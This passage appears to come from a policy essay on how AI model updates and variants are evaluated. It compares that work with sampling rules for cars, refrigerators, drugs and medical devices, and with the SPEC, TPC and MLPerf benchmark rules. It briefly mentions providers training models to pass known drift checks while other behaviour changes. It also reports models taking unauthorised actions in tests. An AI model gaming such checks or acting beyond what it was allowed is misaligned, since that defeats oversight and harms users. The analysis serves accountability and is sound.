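The drift trigger is the most likely to apply to an update like GPT-4o's. The capability trigger probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's evaluations looked good. But drift leads only to new documentation, and OpenAI could have described the update accurately without testing it for sycophancy. A large drift ought to lead to further testing, at least enough to find out what kind of behaviour has changed.

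Setting the drift threshold would be difficult. A statistical test with enough samples will detect almost any change in the weights, so the threshold has to account for the size of the difference as well as its significance. But if a model began to help with one rare kind of dangerous request, its answers to thousands of ordinary prompts might hardly change, so the prompts need to include many that the model should refuse. Providers could also train a model to keep its answers to a known set of prompts the same while its other behavior changed. To counter this, Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set.

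The proposal also doesn't specify which earlier version the developer should compare each update with. Suppose the capability trigger is a gain of five points, and Marlow 2's developer releases five updates that each add two points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, it never has to re-evaluate, even though the model ends up ten points better than M2-40. If it compares each update with the last version it fully evaluated, the third update brings the gain to six points and requires a re-evaluation.

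Somebody has to run a set of tests after every update to apply the capability and drift triggers. To limit costs, the developer can automate these tests and reserve expert work for updates that cross a threshold. Outsiders could check the results with the detection methods above, but a provider's terms of service might forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also want a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by researchers and auditors. Without one, the provider might be the only party able to tell that its model had drifted.

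## How cars, appliances, drugs and medical devices are sampled

Manufacturers of physical products also sell more versions than anyone can test. One car engine may go into several bodies, with different gearboxes, tyres and optional equipment. A drug company may sell the same tablet in three strengths and three bottle sizes. Regulators in these fields have written rules for grouping versions into families, choosing which members to test and extending the results to the rest:

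| Field | What forms a family | Who picks the sample | What the assessment covers | What untested members receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, US | Similar engines under the same limits | The manufacturer | The version it expects to do worst | A pass, if that version passes |
| Car CO2, EU | Cars with the same engine and gearbox | The manufacturer, by a fixed criterion | The cars with the highest and lowest energy demand | Their own calculated value |
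| Refrigerators, US | Units that use energy in essentially the same way | Chance | Usually two or more production units | The same rating |
| Drug shelf life, international | Strengths and pack sizes of one product | The manufacturer, with a justification | The extremes, or a changing subset | A shelf life inferred from the tested versions |
| Medical devices, EU | Categories and generic groups | An outside assessor | The technical files of some devices | Cover under the same certificate |

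### The worst car in the group

In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new vehicle. To get one, it has to show that representative test vehicles meet the limits on pollutants such as carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

The carmaker starts by sorting its cars into test groups. *Test group determination*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets the criteria. Cars in one group must have the same number and arrangement of cylinders and normally fall under the same emission standards. They must also belong to the same durability group, a larger class that the carmaker uses to predict how emissions worsen with age. Engine sizes within a group may differ by up to 15% of the largest engine or 50 cubic inches (about 0.8 litres), whichever is greater, so 2.2-litre and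 3.0-litre engines could share a group.

Brand and body shape matter much less. In the 2013 model year, one test group contained the Hyundai Accent, Hyundai Veloster, Kia Rio and 1.6-litre Kia Soul, according to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014). A carmaker can also ask EPA to let it merge cars that the criteria would separate, but it has to provide evidence that their emissions and durability are similar. Every car in the merged group must then meet the strictest limits that apply to any of them.

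Within each group, the carmaker chooses one configuration for the exhaust tests. The eCFR's *Emission data vehicle selection* requires the configuration that the carmaker expects to be the worst, considering all the regulated pollutants, all the exhaust tests and the effect of air conditioning. The test car's emissions are therefore meant to be an upper bound for the group. Suppose a group has four versions that the carmaker expects to emit 18, 21, 24 and 26 milligrams of a pollutant per mile, and the limit is 30. The carmaker tests the fourth version, measures 27 and infers that the other three would pass. If the second version actually emits 31, the expected order was wrong, and EPA may certify the group even though one version exceeds the limit.

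The car with the dirtiest exhaust may not be the worst in other respects, so the rule has separate provisions for some tests. To choose a car for the fuel vapour test, the carmaker considers features such as the size of the fuel tank and the canister that traps the vapour. In cold-weather tests at 20°F (about −7°C), cars under the older Tier 3 standards must meet limits on both carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. If the carmaker expects different cars to be the worst for these two pollutants, it must test both cars. At ordinary temperatures, one car still represents its group for every exhaust pollutant.

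The choice depends on the carmaker's prediction, and the rule requires only that this prediction reflect "good engineering judgment". The carmaker may also substitute an equivalent or worse configuration, or reuse suitable data from earlier tests. EPA therefore tests about 15% of models itself each year, according to its *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, using pre-production cars that the manufacturers supply. These can differ from production cars, so EPA also tests cars already on the road.

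An EPA certificate covers only cars that match the design described in the application in all material respects. A carmaker can therefore break the law by selling a car that doesn't, even if nobody shows that the car exceeds a pollution limit.

### How Hyundai and Kia overstated their fuel economy

In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy ratings of about 900,000 cars that they had already sold in the United States. WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty* (2012) put this at 35% of their sales for the 2011 to 2013 model years. Choosing a different car to represent each group wouldn't have prevented the error, which came from a measurement made before the laboratory test:

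1. A driver takes the car to an outdoor track, brings it up to a high speed and lets it coast in neutral.
2. Testers measure how quickly it slows down and calculate the road load, the total force from air resistance, tyres and internal friction.
3. In the laboratory, they put the car on rollers and set the rollers to resist with that force.
4. They drive a standard cycle on the rollers and measure the fuel consumption and emissions.

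If the force from the second step is too low, the car burns less fuel on the rollers than it would on a road, so the laboratory can get the wrong result even if it runs the fourth step perfectly on the right car.

EPA found several practices that together made the road load too low. Hyundai and Kia tested only in a range of temperatures at which their cars coasted farther, and prepared the tyres to get the best results. They chose favourable results from a large number of runs instead of using the average. In some cases they relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. The companies attributed the discrepancies to procedural errors at their joint testing operations in Korea, according to FI Magazine. They later settled with the government, so no court had to decide between the two accounts.

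Choosing favourable runs has the same effect as choosing the best of several checkpoints. If the road loads from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest of ten will be about 3% too low on average ($1.54\times2\%$). Averaging all ten runs would remove that error, but not the effect of a tailwind that helped the car in most of them.

A notice that EPA published in 2012 lists the old and new ratings in miles per gallon. These are some of them for the 2013 model year:

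| Car | City, old | City, new | Highway, old | Highway, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Elantra 1.8, automatic | 29 | 28 | 40 | 38 |
| Hyundai Accent, automatic | 30 | 28 | 40 | 37 |
| Kia Rio Eco, automatic | 31 | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| Kia Soul Eco 2.0 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 29 |

Most of the label ratings fell by only one or two miles per gallon. But many of the cars had been rated at exactly 40 on the highway, a useful number for advertising, and all of those on EPA's list fell below 40.

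Drivers had complained about Hyundai's ratings, and EPA's laboratory had noticed discrepancies in its own tests. EPA then ran coastdown tests on production cars from many manufacturers and found higher road loads for Hyundai and Kia than the companies had reported. Repeating only the roller test with the reported road loads would probably have reproduced the companies' mistake.

Testing by family made the consequences larger. The settlement covered about 1.18 million cars in 13 test groups, an average of about 91,000 per group. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty and gave up emission credits worth an estimated $200 million or more. They also had to reorganise their certification group and audit their cars until the reforms were complete. The decree required an audit team independent of the original testers and without access to their data, which would have made it harder to steer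 the audit results towards the old ones.

Other carmakers have made errors in road load. Ford told EPA that it had underestimated factors such as air resistance and tyre friction. It relabelled six models, and the combined rating of the Lincoln MKZ Hybrid fell from 45 to 38 miles per gallon. When EPA audited the 2014 Mini Cooper, it found road loads above those that BMW had reported. The Mini still met the emission standards, but its fuel economy ratings had to come down by one to four miles per gallon. A small test error can make a published rating wrong even when the car is far enough below the emission limit to pass anyway. Road-load audits wouldn't catch a car whose software behaves differently during a test, as it did in some Volkswagens.

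### Interpolating between two cars in Europe

A worst-case test can establish that every car in a family is below an emissions limit, but it gives a poor estimate of emissions from the cleaner cars. In the EU, manufacturers calculate a carbon dioxide figure for each car by interpolation under the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), so a car with wider tyres may have a slightly higher figure than another of the same model.

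Cars in an interpolation family share the features that determine how efficiently they turn fuel into motion, such as the engine and gearbox, but can differ in weight, tyres and aerodynamics. The version of the rules on EUR-Lex (2020), the EU's legal database, also requires cars of one approved type to fall within a single range of CO2 values and have the same kinds of pollution controls.

The manufacturer tests two cars, called H and L, with the highest and lowest energy demand in the family. Energy demand is the energy needed at the wheels to drive the test cycle. To calculate it, the manufacturer takes the force needed at each moment to overcome air and rolling resistance and accelerate the car's mass, multiplies it by the distance covered, and adds up the results, leaving out the moments when the car needs no driving force. Any other car $x$ in the family then gets the value

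$$C_x=C_L+\frac{E_x-E_L}{E_H-E_L}\,(C_H-C_L)$$

where $C$ is the carbon dioxide in grams per kilometre and $E$ is the energy demand. The fraction measures how far the car lies between L and H. In this invented family, the tests give 130 g/km for L and 150 g/km for H:

| Car | Energy demand over the cycle | Carbon dioxide | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11.0 MJ | 130 g/km | Test |
| Light options | 11.5 MJ | 135 g/km | Calculation |
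| Average options | 12.0 MJ | 140 g/km | Calculation |
| H | 13.0 MJ | 150 g/km | Test |

The car with average options is halfway between L and H, so its value is $130+0.5\times20=140$ g/km.

Interpolation assumes that emissions rise linearly with energy demand. This is plausible when the engine and gearbox stay the same, because a car that needs more energy has to burn more fuel at about the same efficiency. But the two tests can't confirm it. If the middle car emitted 143 g/km, the calculated value would be 3 g/km too low even though both end results were correct. Keeping the family's range of values narrow limits the size of such errors.

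The EU used similar calculations to convert WLTP results into values for the NEDC, an older test it was phasing out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) calculates a car's road load from its mass, rolling resistance and aerodynamic drag, then its energy demand, and finally its carbon dioxide value by interpolation. It also covers families in which the manufacturer tests only H. H's value then applies to every car in the family, because there is no second result to interpolate from. In the example above, the manufacturer would avoid one test but would have to report 150 g/km instead of 140 for the average car.

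The rules for conversion to the older test leave manufacturers less freedom to choose a favourable result than Hyundai and Kia took. The higher carbon dioxide result counts if there are two approval tests, and the median counts if there are three. The higher of two equally noisy results is about half a standard deviation too high on average, which disadvantages the manufacturer. The median of three is unbiased if the noise is symmetric.

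Manufacturers can also benefit from the tolerances that any practical test needs. No driver can follow a prescribed speed exactly, for example, and one who stays slightly below it throughout may use less fuel. A later amendment on EUR-Lex states that manufacturers shouldn't exploit the tolerances, and introduces a method for correcting results to what the car would have produced under the exact test conditions. It also calls for data on the average fuel consumption of cars in real use, which could reveal errors that both laboratory tests share, including a mistake in the assumed road load.

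### Refrigerators chosen at random

Two refrigerators of the same design can use different amounts of electricity because of small variations in their parts and assembly. The US Department of Energy (DOE) therefore requires manufacturers to base a design's rating on a random sample of production units. The manufacturer can't choose which units represent the product, unlike a carmaker choosing its worst version or a developer choosing a checkpoint.

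The eCFR's *General Provisions* defines a basic model as all units of a product type from one manufacturer that have the same primary energy source and essentially identical characteristics affecting energy or water use. A white refrigerator and a steel one can belong to the same basic model even if their model numbers differ, but a version with a less efficient compressor would belong to a different basic model.

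The sampling rules are in Part 429 of the energy regulations, published as the eCFR's *Certification, Compliance, and Enforcement for Consumer Products and Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2011). A manufacturer normally has to test at least two units. For refrigerators, the rated energy use must be at least as high as the larger of two numbers: the sample mean, and the upper 95% confidence limit of the true mean divided by 1.10. In symbols,

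$$\text{rating}\ \ge\ \max\left(\bar x,\ \frac{\bar x+t\,s/\sqrt n}{1.10}\right)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the $n$ tested units and $s$ is their standard deviation. The factor $t$ comes from Student's $t$ distribution and is larger for small samples, because a few units give a poor estimate of how much the rest vary.

Suppose four refrigerators use 400, 410, 405 and 395 kWh a year. Their mean is 402.5 and their standard deviation is about 6.5. For four units $t$ is 2.353, so the upper limit is

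$$402.5+2.353\times\frac{6.455}{\sqrt4}\approx410.1$$

Dividing by 1.10 gives about 373. The mean is larger, so the rating can't be below 402.5, which the manufacturer rounds to 403. It can't advertise its best unit's result of 395, though it may choose a rating above 403 to be cautious.

The confidence limit matters more when the sample is small or the units vary widely. If the manufacturer had tested only two units, at 390 and 415 kWh, the mean would still be 402.5. But $t$ for two units is 6.314, which puts the upper limit at about 481 and the minimum rating at 438. The manufacturer would have to rate the model about 35 kWh above the mean because it had tested too few units to show that they were consistent. Testing more units would probably let it claim a lower figure.

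Random selection works only if the manufacturer reports the sample it drew. A manufacturer that secretly drew five samples of four refrigerators and reported the lowest mean would understate consumption by about 4 kWh on average ($1.16\times3.2$, where 3.2 is the standard error from the first example). That is less than 1% of the rating, so a manufacturer gains little by cheating on a product this consistent.

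The rule for room air conditioners has the same structure but is stricter, with a 97.5% confidence limit and a divisor of 1.05. The minimum rating exceeds the mean of two units when they differ by more than about 0.8%, compared with about 3.2% for refrigerators.

Central air conditioners are harder to rate because customers can combine an outdoor unit with various indoor units and components. DOE therefore departs from its usual requirement of one rating for the whole basic model. If otherwise identical systems have different parts that draw power while the system is off, such as a heater that keeps the compressor warm, the manufacturer has to rate the version whose parts draw the most. It may also publish a better figure for a version that draws less, but only under a different model number. Similarly, if a system works with several refrigerants and the manufacturer publishes a single rating,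 that rating can't be better than the system's performance with the least efficient one. A manufacturer can therefore publish one conservative rating for several versions or a separate rating for each.

Manufacturers must certify a basic model before selling it and again every year. The certification report includes the number of units tested. If the manufacturer relied on calculation, it must enter zero and name the method it used. The manufacturer may replace a component with a similar one without new tests if energy use doesn't change. A modification that makes the product less efficient and changes its rating creates a new basic model, which the manufacturer must certify before selling it.

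The US Department of Energy (DOE) can check a rating by selecting units itself. Under the enforcement rules reproduced on FindLaw, it draws a random batch from a warehouse or distributor, then picks units at random from that batch. It can also obtain units from retailers, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare special ones. The first sample must normally contain at least four units, according to the text on CustomsMobile. DOE uses the variation among these units to calculate 95% limits around the legal standard, so that the test allows for ordinary differences between units.

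If DOE finds a violation, the consequences apply to the whole family under the eCFR rule *Notice of noncompliance and notice to cease distribution of a basic model*. Grouping many model numbers into one basic model reduces testing, but a single finding of noncompliance can then stop sales of all of them.

### Bracketing and matrixing in drug tests

A drug company must show that its product stays stable until its expiry date. It stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at intervals, sometimes over several years. A tablet sold in three strengths and three bottle sizes has nine combinations, and testing three batches of each would take 27 sets of samples at each interval. The guideline ICH Q1D, from an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers, describes two ways to test fewer. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) page *ICH Q1D Bracketing and matrixing designs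 for stability testing of drug substances* lists it as in effect.

With bracketing, the company tests only the extremes. The guideline's example is a product in strengths of 50, 75 and 100 mg and containers of 15, 100 and 500 ml:

| Container | 50 mg | 75 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | Three batches | Not tested | Three batches |
| 100 ml | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 500 ml | Three batches | Not tested | Three batches |

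The company tests the four corners at every interval, which takes 12 sets of samples instead of 27. It infers the stability of the other five combinations, including the 75 mg strength in the 100 ml container, although no tested combination has that strength or that container size.

This inference is appropriate only if the company can show that the versions it tests are the extremes, a condition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes in its version of the guideline. They must be the extremes of whatever makes the drug deteriorate, which aren't necessarily the versions with the highest and lowest numbers on the label. If the 75 mg tablet contained a different binding agent, it might absorb more moisture than either of the others. A medium-sized bottle could also have the thinnest wall or the leakiest cap.

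ICH Q1D is more cautious than the EU's car rules when the two extremes give different results. It treats an intermediate version as no more stable than the less stable extreme. If the 50 mg tablets are stable for 36 months and the 100 mg tablets for 24, the 75 mg tablets get 24 months, whereas interpolation would give them 30. This caution makes sense because a shelf life that is too long could leave patients with a degraded drug, while a CO2 value that is slightly too low misleads a car's buyer by only a few grams.

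With matrixing, the company changes which combinations it tests from one interval to the next. *What is the Difference between Bracketing and Matrixing?* explains that the company tests every combination at least once over the course of the study. Take a product that comes in only two strengths and two bottle sizes. The company could test all four combinations at the beginning and end, and two at each interval in between:

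| Combination | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg, small bottle | Test | Test | – | Test | Test |
| 50 mg, large bottle | Test | – | Test | – | Test |
| 100 mg, small bottle | Test | – | Test | – | Test |
| 100 mg, large bottle | Test | Test | – | Test | Test |

This schedule takes 14 tests per batch instead of 20. At each interval, the company assumes that the combinations it tests represent the ones it leaves out. If 50 mg tablets in the large bottle begin to deteriorate at six months, the company can't detect the problem in its tests of that combination until month 12. A bracketing study would never test that combination, because it leaves out the middle versions entirely.

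Under EMA's text of the guideline, a company deciding whether it can justify matrixing should consider how stable the product is and how much its existing data vary. If measurements are noisy, a year's gap between tests could hide a real decline or make a stable product look unstable. The guideline also calls for careful scientific justification for using both methods in one study, because the company would be inferring the stability of the middle versions from extremes it had tested at only some of the time points.

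Most of the protection against error therefore comes before the study, when regulators can challenge the company's reasons for leaving tests out. Once a bracketing study has begun, good results at both extremes can't make up for having chosen the wrong ones. To catch that mistake, regulators would need data from the middle versions, such as later tests of batches on the market.

### Technical files for medical devices

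Some medical device manufacturers have hundreds of products that do different things, so there may be no meaningful highest and lowest version to test. The EU instead relies on sampling across the range for intermediate-risk devices, which are Classes IIa and IIb for ordinary medical devices and Classes B and C for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

The sampler is a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates to assess manufacturers. It follows the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (MDCG 2019-13, published in 2019). The group consists of representatives of the EU's member countries, and its guidance isn't an official position of the European Commission.

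The notified body examines the device's technical documentation, in which the manufacturer describes the design and presents evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. Because the body reviews the manufacturer's evidence, it can find a missing study or a weak argument but may miss a defect that the manufacturer's own tests did not detect.

Notified bodies sample riskier devices from narrower groups. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, they must examine at least one device from each category for Classes IIa and B, and at least one from each generic device group for Classes IIb and C. A generic group is narrower than a category and contains devices with similar purposes or technology. Suppose a manufacturer has 60 devices in 4 categories, which divide into 15 generic groups. Before issuing a certificate, the notified body would have to examine at least 4 files if the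 devices were in Class IIa, and at least 15 if they were in Class IIb.

These minimums produce a covering set, with something from every part of the range. But the notified body must also ensure "adequate coverage of devices on a representative basis", according to the guidance quoted in FDAnews' *EU Group Issues Guidance on Sampling*. Under EU law, it must consider how novel the technology is, how similar the devices are in design and manufacture, what they are for, and what earlier assessments found. It can therefore choose a new and unusual device over the familiar one that the manufacturer might have preferred to show.

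The notified body also assesses the manufacturer's quality management system, the procedures by which the company designs, makes and checks its products. If the system is sound and the sampled files are good, the files for the other devices are probably good too, because the same system produced them. This inference is weaker if separate teams or factories follow the same written procedures with different degrees of care.

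After issuing the certificate, the notified body takes further samples during surveillance. According to MedTech Europe (2025), an industry association, the current rule for diagnostics is to sample 15% of the devices under surveillance, which the notified body may reduce to 5%. The notified body must examine at least one file at each annual visit. It covers more of the device range by choosing different files each year, and it can return to an area where it found problems.

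The rotation may be very slow. QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released* reports that a December 2024 revision changed only the footnote about this fraction, to account for how long certificates are valid. If the percentages apply to a five-year certificate and no file is sampled twice, covering every device would take more than 30 years at 15% and 100 years at 5%. Many products would leave the market long before they were sampled.

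The lower percentage makes little difference to small manufacturers, because they still have to show at least one file a year. For a manufacturer with 40 devices, a 15% sample is six files and a 5% sample is two, but the yearly minimum would raise the two to five over five annual visits. For a manufacturer with 200 devices, the sample falls from 30 files to 10. MedTech Europe, whose members would benefit from a smaller sample, cites the percentages in a study of what sampling costs them. The guidance is still changing, and the European Commission plans to revise it.

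Reviewing fewer files also raises the chance of missing a problem. Suppose 10 of the 200 devices have seriously flawed files. If the notified body chose at random, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 81% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 41% of the time. Choosing the riskiest devices should improve those odds. But even the larger random sample would contain an average of only 1.5 of the ten flawed files, so the notified body would need to look beyond its planned sample to find the rest.

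## What computing benchmarks require of the tested system

Like AI developers, computer makers can mislead buyers by publishing a score from a system that nobody can order. The organisations behind the main computing benchmarks have rules against this, and rival vendors do much of the work of checking compliance.

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, tests how fast computers carry out demanding calculations. The rules below are for its current processor benchmark, SPEC CPU 2026. TPC (2024), the Transaction Processing Performance Council, sets policies for database system tests, which usually include the price. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how quickly hardware and its software can train or run AI models. This section uses the MLPerf rules as of May 2024.

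### How soon customers must be able to buy it

A vendor may publish a SPEC result before its system ships, but every component must be generally available within three months of publication. The vendor must state the planned availability dates. If a date slips past the three-month limit, the result becomes non-compliant.

A vendor can test with an unfinished compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, if it has committed to including the features that affect speed in the final product. SPEC's example of due diligence is a memo in which the compiler's project leader says that the test version accurately represents the planned product and gives a shipping date. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar claim when they called early checkpoints "representative", but they didn't have to withdraw anything if the final model turned out differently.

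If a SPEC vendor learns that its production system will score more than 1.75% lower overall than the published result, it must publish a new result, and the old one becomes non-compliant. This duty ends once the system is on sale. If a later firmware update slows the machine, SPEC only encourages the vendor to republish, so an old SPEC score can go out of date much as a system card can.

TPC gives vendors 185 days, a limit that replaced six months in December 2006. Its main benchmarks also require a price for the whole system. If a priced component is later no longer sold, the vendor has six months to update or remove the report, unless the result has become historical.

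### What the vendor must disclose

SPEC requires testers to disclose enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result independently, including every setting that differs from the default and any background services they switched off, if these affect performance. In one of SPEC's invented examples, a company's installation script makes 278 undocumented changes to a computer, some of which no one remembers. The tester is still responsible for finding the changes that matter, and decides to start again from the software that customers receive.

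A vendor also can't report only its fastest run. It either runs each program three times and uses the median, or runs it twice and uses the slower time, much like the EU's rule for repeated carbon dioxide tests. It may still try many compiler settings and keep the best. Customers can copy those settings and get most of the benefit.

SPEC limits this tuning by defining two kinds of score. A vendor can choose different settings for each program to get a "peak" score, but must use one common set for a "base" score, which is closer to what a customer gets without tuning. A vendor that publishes a peak score on SPEC's website must also publish the base score there. If it publishes the peak score elsewhere, it must supply the base score on request. OpenAI's launch scores for Astra, each the highest at any effort setting, resemble peak scores. The equivalent of a base score would come from running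 Astra at one effort setting on every test.

Vendors can publish performance figures that don't meet the rules if they print "est." or "estimated" next to each number. A footnote isn't enough. SPEC retires the 2017 edition of its processor benchmark on November 17, 2026, and anyone who publishes a result from it after that must also disclose the retirement.

For its Enterprise benchmarks, TPC requires a full disclosure report on the day the vendor announces the result. The report must include everything another member needs to recreate the test, including source code, configuration files and any outside price quotes. A TPC-certified auditor must approve the result before TPC lists it. The vendor pays the auditor directly, which is a conflict of interest, but competitors can also examine the report. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest.

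SPEC and TPC also restrict applying one system's result to another. A SPEC result covers only the system the vendor tested. TPC lets a vendor reuse a result for the same system under another name, but only if its performance and functions are unchanged. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 couldn't share a result under this rule, even though they have the same weights, because their safeguards make them work differently.

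### Benchmark specials

A vendor can sell the system it tested, describe it fully and still mislead buyers, if it has tuned the system to the benchmark and little else. SPEC calls such tuning a "benchmark special" when it doesn't reasonably apply to real programs that other people have written. Three signs count heavily against an optimisation:

- It recognises a SPEC program, for example by its name or file path.
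- The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input files or output files.
- It depends on information that the vendor could have obtained only from the benchmark beforehand.

The vendor can defend the optimisation by showing that it also speeds up independent, real-world code. The vendor must run that code ten times with the optimisation and ten times without, and the median must improve by more than 1.75%. If critics and vendor both prove their case, or neither does, SPEC considers less definite evidence, such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation would ever arise in ordinary software.

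Clause 0.2 of TPC's benchmark standards also prohibits benchmark specials. Breaching it makes a result non-compliant, even if the breach hardly changed the score.

SPEC has enforced its ban on a large scale. Connatser reports in *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* that SPEC invalidated the results under earlier rules because Intel's compiler had used unfair optimisations to raise performance. Requiring the processors to be on sale by a deadline wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem was how the compiler treated the test. Similar complaints date back to at least 2003, when Nvidia was accused of including an optimisation for the benchmark 3DMark 2003 in its graphics driver.

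SPEC's distinction is useful for judging AI system prompts. Astra's instructions for FrontierCode resemble part of the Codex prompt, so they probably help with real work too. A prompt that listed the quirks of FrontierCode's grader would be much closer to a benchmark special.

### Who can challenge a result

Any SPEC member can ask for the raw files behind a public result, even if the vendor never submitted the result to SPEC. The vendor must supply the files within ten working days, and the files then become public. In SPEC's example, a competitor learns from the files that a system needed 50 chips to score 1,000, and can then advertise its own score of 999 with 25 chips. SPEC can also require a vendor to correct a fault or run the test again.

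TPC handles objections more formally. A member sends its objection to the vendor, which has seven days to answer. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, an advisory board of seven member representatives hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. Board members may vote even when their own companies are involved.

A result is non-compliant if violations changed its performance or price-performance figures by more than 2% in total. Some failures, including a missed availability date, make a result non-compliant regardless of their size. If a deviation is insignificant, the vendor can keep the result but must add a note within 30 days that explains the deviation and quantifies its effect.

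TPC continues a review even if the vendor withdraws the result. A withdrawn result stays on TPC's list for 120 days with the reason for its withdrawal, such as a ruling against it. Once a result has been listed for 185 days and the system has been available for 60 days, the vendor can no longer withdraw the result and can only have it marked as historical. By contrast, readers had to rely on archived copies to see the replaced scores in OpenAI's launch post for Astra.

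### MLPerf's three categories

MLPerf accepts results from systems that customers can't buy yet, but puts them in a separate category:

| Category | What customers can get | What the vendor must do later |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The system, for purchase or rent | Nothing further |
| Preview | Not yet the system | Submit it as available, with performance at least as good |
| Research, development or internal | Possibly nothing | Nothing, but it must wait before submitting the same components as available |

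An available system must have a price, at least one outside customer and public evidence that it is on sale. Other customers must be able to get it without "early access" approval. Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to vetted partners, would probably fail that last condition.

A vendor that submits a preview result to MLPerf must enter the system as available in the next round, or in the first round at least 140 days after the preview if that is later. The system must show "equal or better performance (allowing for noise)", or MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. The rule doesn't give a percentage for noise. The vendor has to match its earlier performance on every previewed benchmark that is still comparable, so it can't preview several impressive scores and match only one. If the vendor also measured power, MLPerf compares performance for a given amount of power, so the vendor can't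 make up a shortfall by using more electricity.

Large companies use the preview category. AIwire's *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry’s Focus on New Systems* (2024) reports preview entries with AI chips due to be generally available by the next round, including Google's Trillium and Nvidia's B200.

A vendor that isn't ready to make this commitment can use the research category, but it then can't submit those components as available until the round after next or for 221 days, whichever is longer. This discourages vendors from using the research category to advertise a product that is nearly ready.

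For a preview, a vendor can keep its software private if it gives an identifier, such as a checksum, which works like Replicate's content hashes. If the vendor later releases the file, anyone can check whether it is the one that was tested.

Before publication, submitters review one another's entries and vote on disputes they can't settle by discussion. Their committee may excuse a mistake that affects performance by less than 2%. After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result if correcting a rule violation would lower performance by more than 5%.

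### An unreleased Marlow 2 variant under each set of rules

Suppose Marlow 2's developer releases checkpoint 40 on March 3 and, on the same day, publishes a score of 80% on 200 programming tasks for an unreleased variant, M2-X. It plans to sell M2-X in the spring. On May 20 it releases the variant after some further safety training, and the released version scores 78%. If the three sets of rules applied to AI models, they would have these effects:

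| | SPEC | TPC | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on March 3 | Planned release date | Planned release date and price | "Preview" |
| Deadline | June 3 | September 4 | First round from July 21, or the next round if later |
| Release at 78% | Publish 78%; the 80% becomes non-compliant | Probably withdraw 80% and submit 78% as a new result | Probably acceptable |
| No release | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Marked invalid |

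SPEC's and MLPerf's rules give different results for the released version because their tolerances differ. A fall from 80% to 78% is a relative drop of 2.5%, which exceeds SPEC's limit of 1.75%. But the drop is only four tasks, which could easily be chance, so MLPerf's allowance for noise should cover it. SPEC's limit would be too tight for a test of this size, because it equals 2.8 tasks and three more failures would exceed it.

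The outcome under TPC's rules depends on whether the extra training made M2-X a different system. The training changed the weights, so a competitor could argue that the version that scored 80% never went on sale, in which case the size of the drop wouldn't matter. The main review would end on May 2, before anyone could buy the model. But TPC keeps a second phase open until 60 days after release, here July 19, for anything that reviewers couldn't examine earlier, so competitors would have two months to test the released version.

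All three would require the developer to describe the test configuration on March 3, including the harness, system prompt and reasoning effort. STREAM accepts an estimate of how the tested version differs from the deployed one, but these three would also require the developer to deliver the version it tested.

The developer would have to keep the label when advertising the score. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone comparing two results to identify a difference in category in the main text, table or figure. If the developer compared M2-X's 80% with the score of a rival's available model, it would have to print "preview" there. LMArena's "preliminary" label on scores from before a chatbot's release serves the same purpose.

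If the developer had no plans to sell M2-X, it couldn't publish the 80% score as a compliant SPEC or TPC result. It could call the score an estimate under SPEC's rules, or enter it in MLPerf's research category. The chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for voters would also have belonged in the research category, unless Meta had committed to releasing it.

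## Where the comparisons with other fields fail

Regulators can rely on a small sample of cars because engineers can usually predict which version will do worst, everyone has agreed how to drive the car during the test, and a sceptic can buy one and check the result. AI developers and their critics often lack these advantages, so they may learn little from copying a rule that works well for cars.

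### Predicting which version is worst

A US carmaker has to predict which version of a car will pollute most, and its engineers can use physics to do so. AI developers have no comparable theory that links a model's size or training to each of its behaviours.

OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 family are a good example of the difficulty. Sol is the strongest of the three models on a health test based on clinicians' conversations, and Luna is the weakest. The other rows give the share of realistic office tasks that ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase:

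| GPT-5.6 family | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health test (higher is better) | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| Misaligned outcomes without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Misaligned outcomes with the policy | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

Terra, the middle model, misbehaved least. Luna was worst without the policy and Sol was worst with it, though they differed by only about a point in each case, which may be noise. A developer that had to name the worst version in advance would have needed to know the configuration as well as the model.

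Bracketing by testing only Sol and Luna would have made Terra look worse than it was. That error is fairly harmless, but in the message-board test, bracketing would have missed the unauthorised actions of GPT-6 Sol, the middle model in its family.

Predictions are more reliable between closely related abilities, as with the GPT-6 models' cyber scores, than between different ones, as GPT-6 Sol's and Astra's biology scores show. But a developer mainly needs predictions for expert red teaming and uplift trials, since it can run automated tests on every model.

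### Identical copies with varying answers

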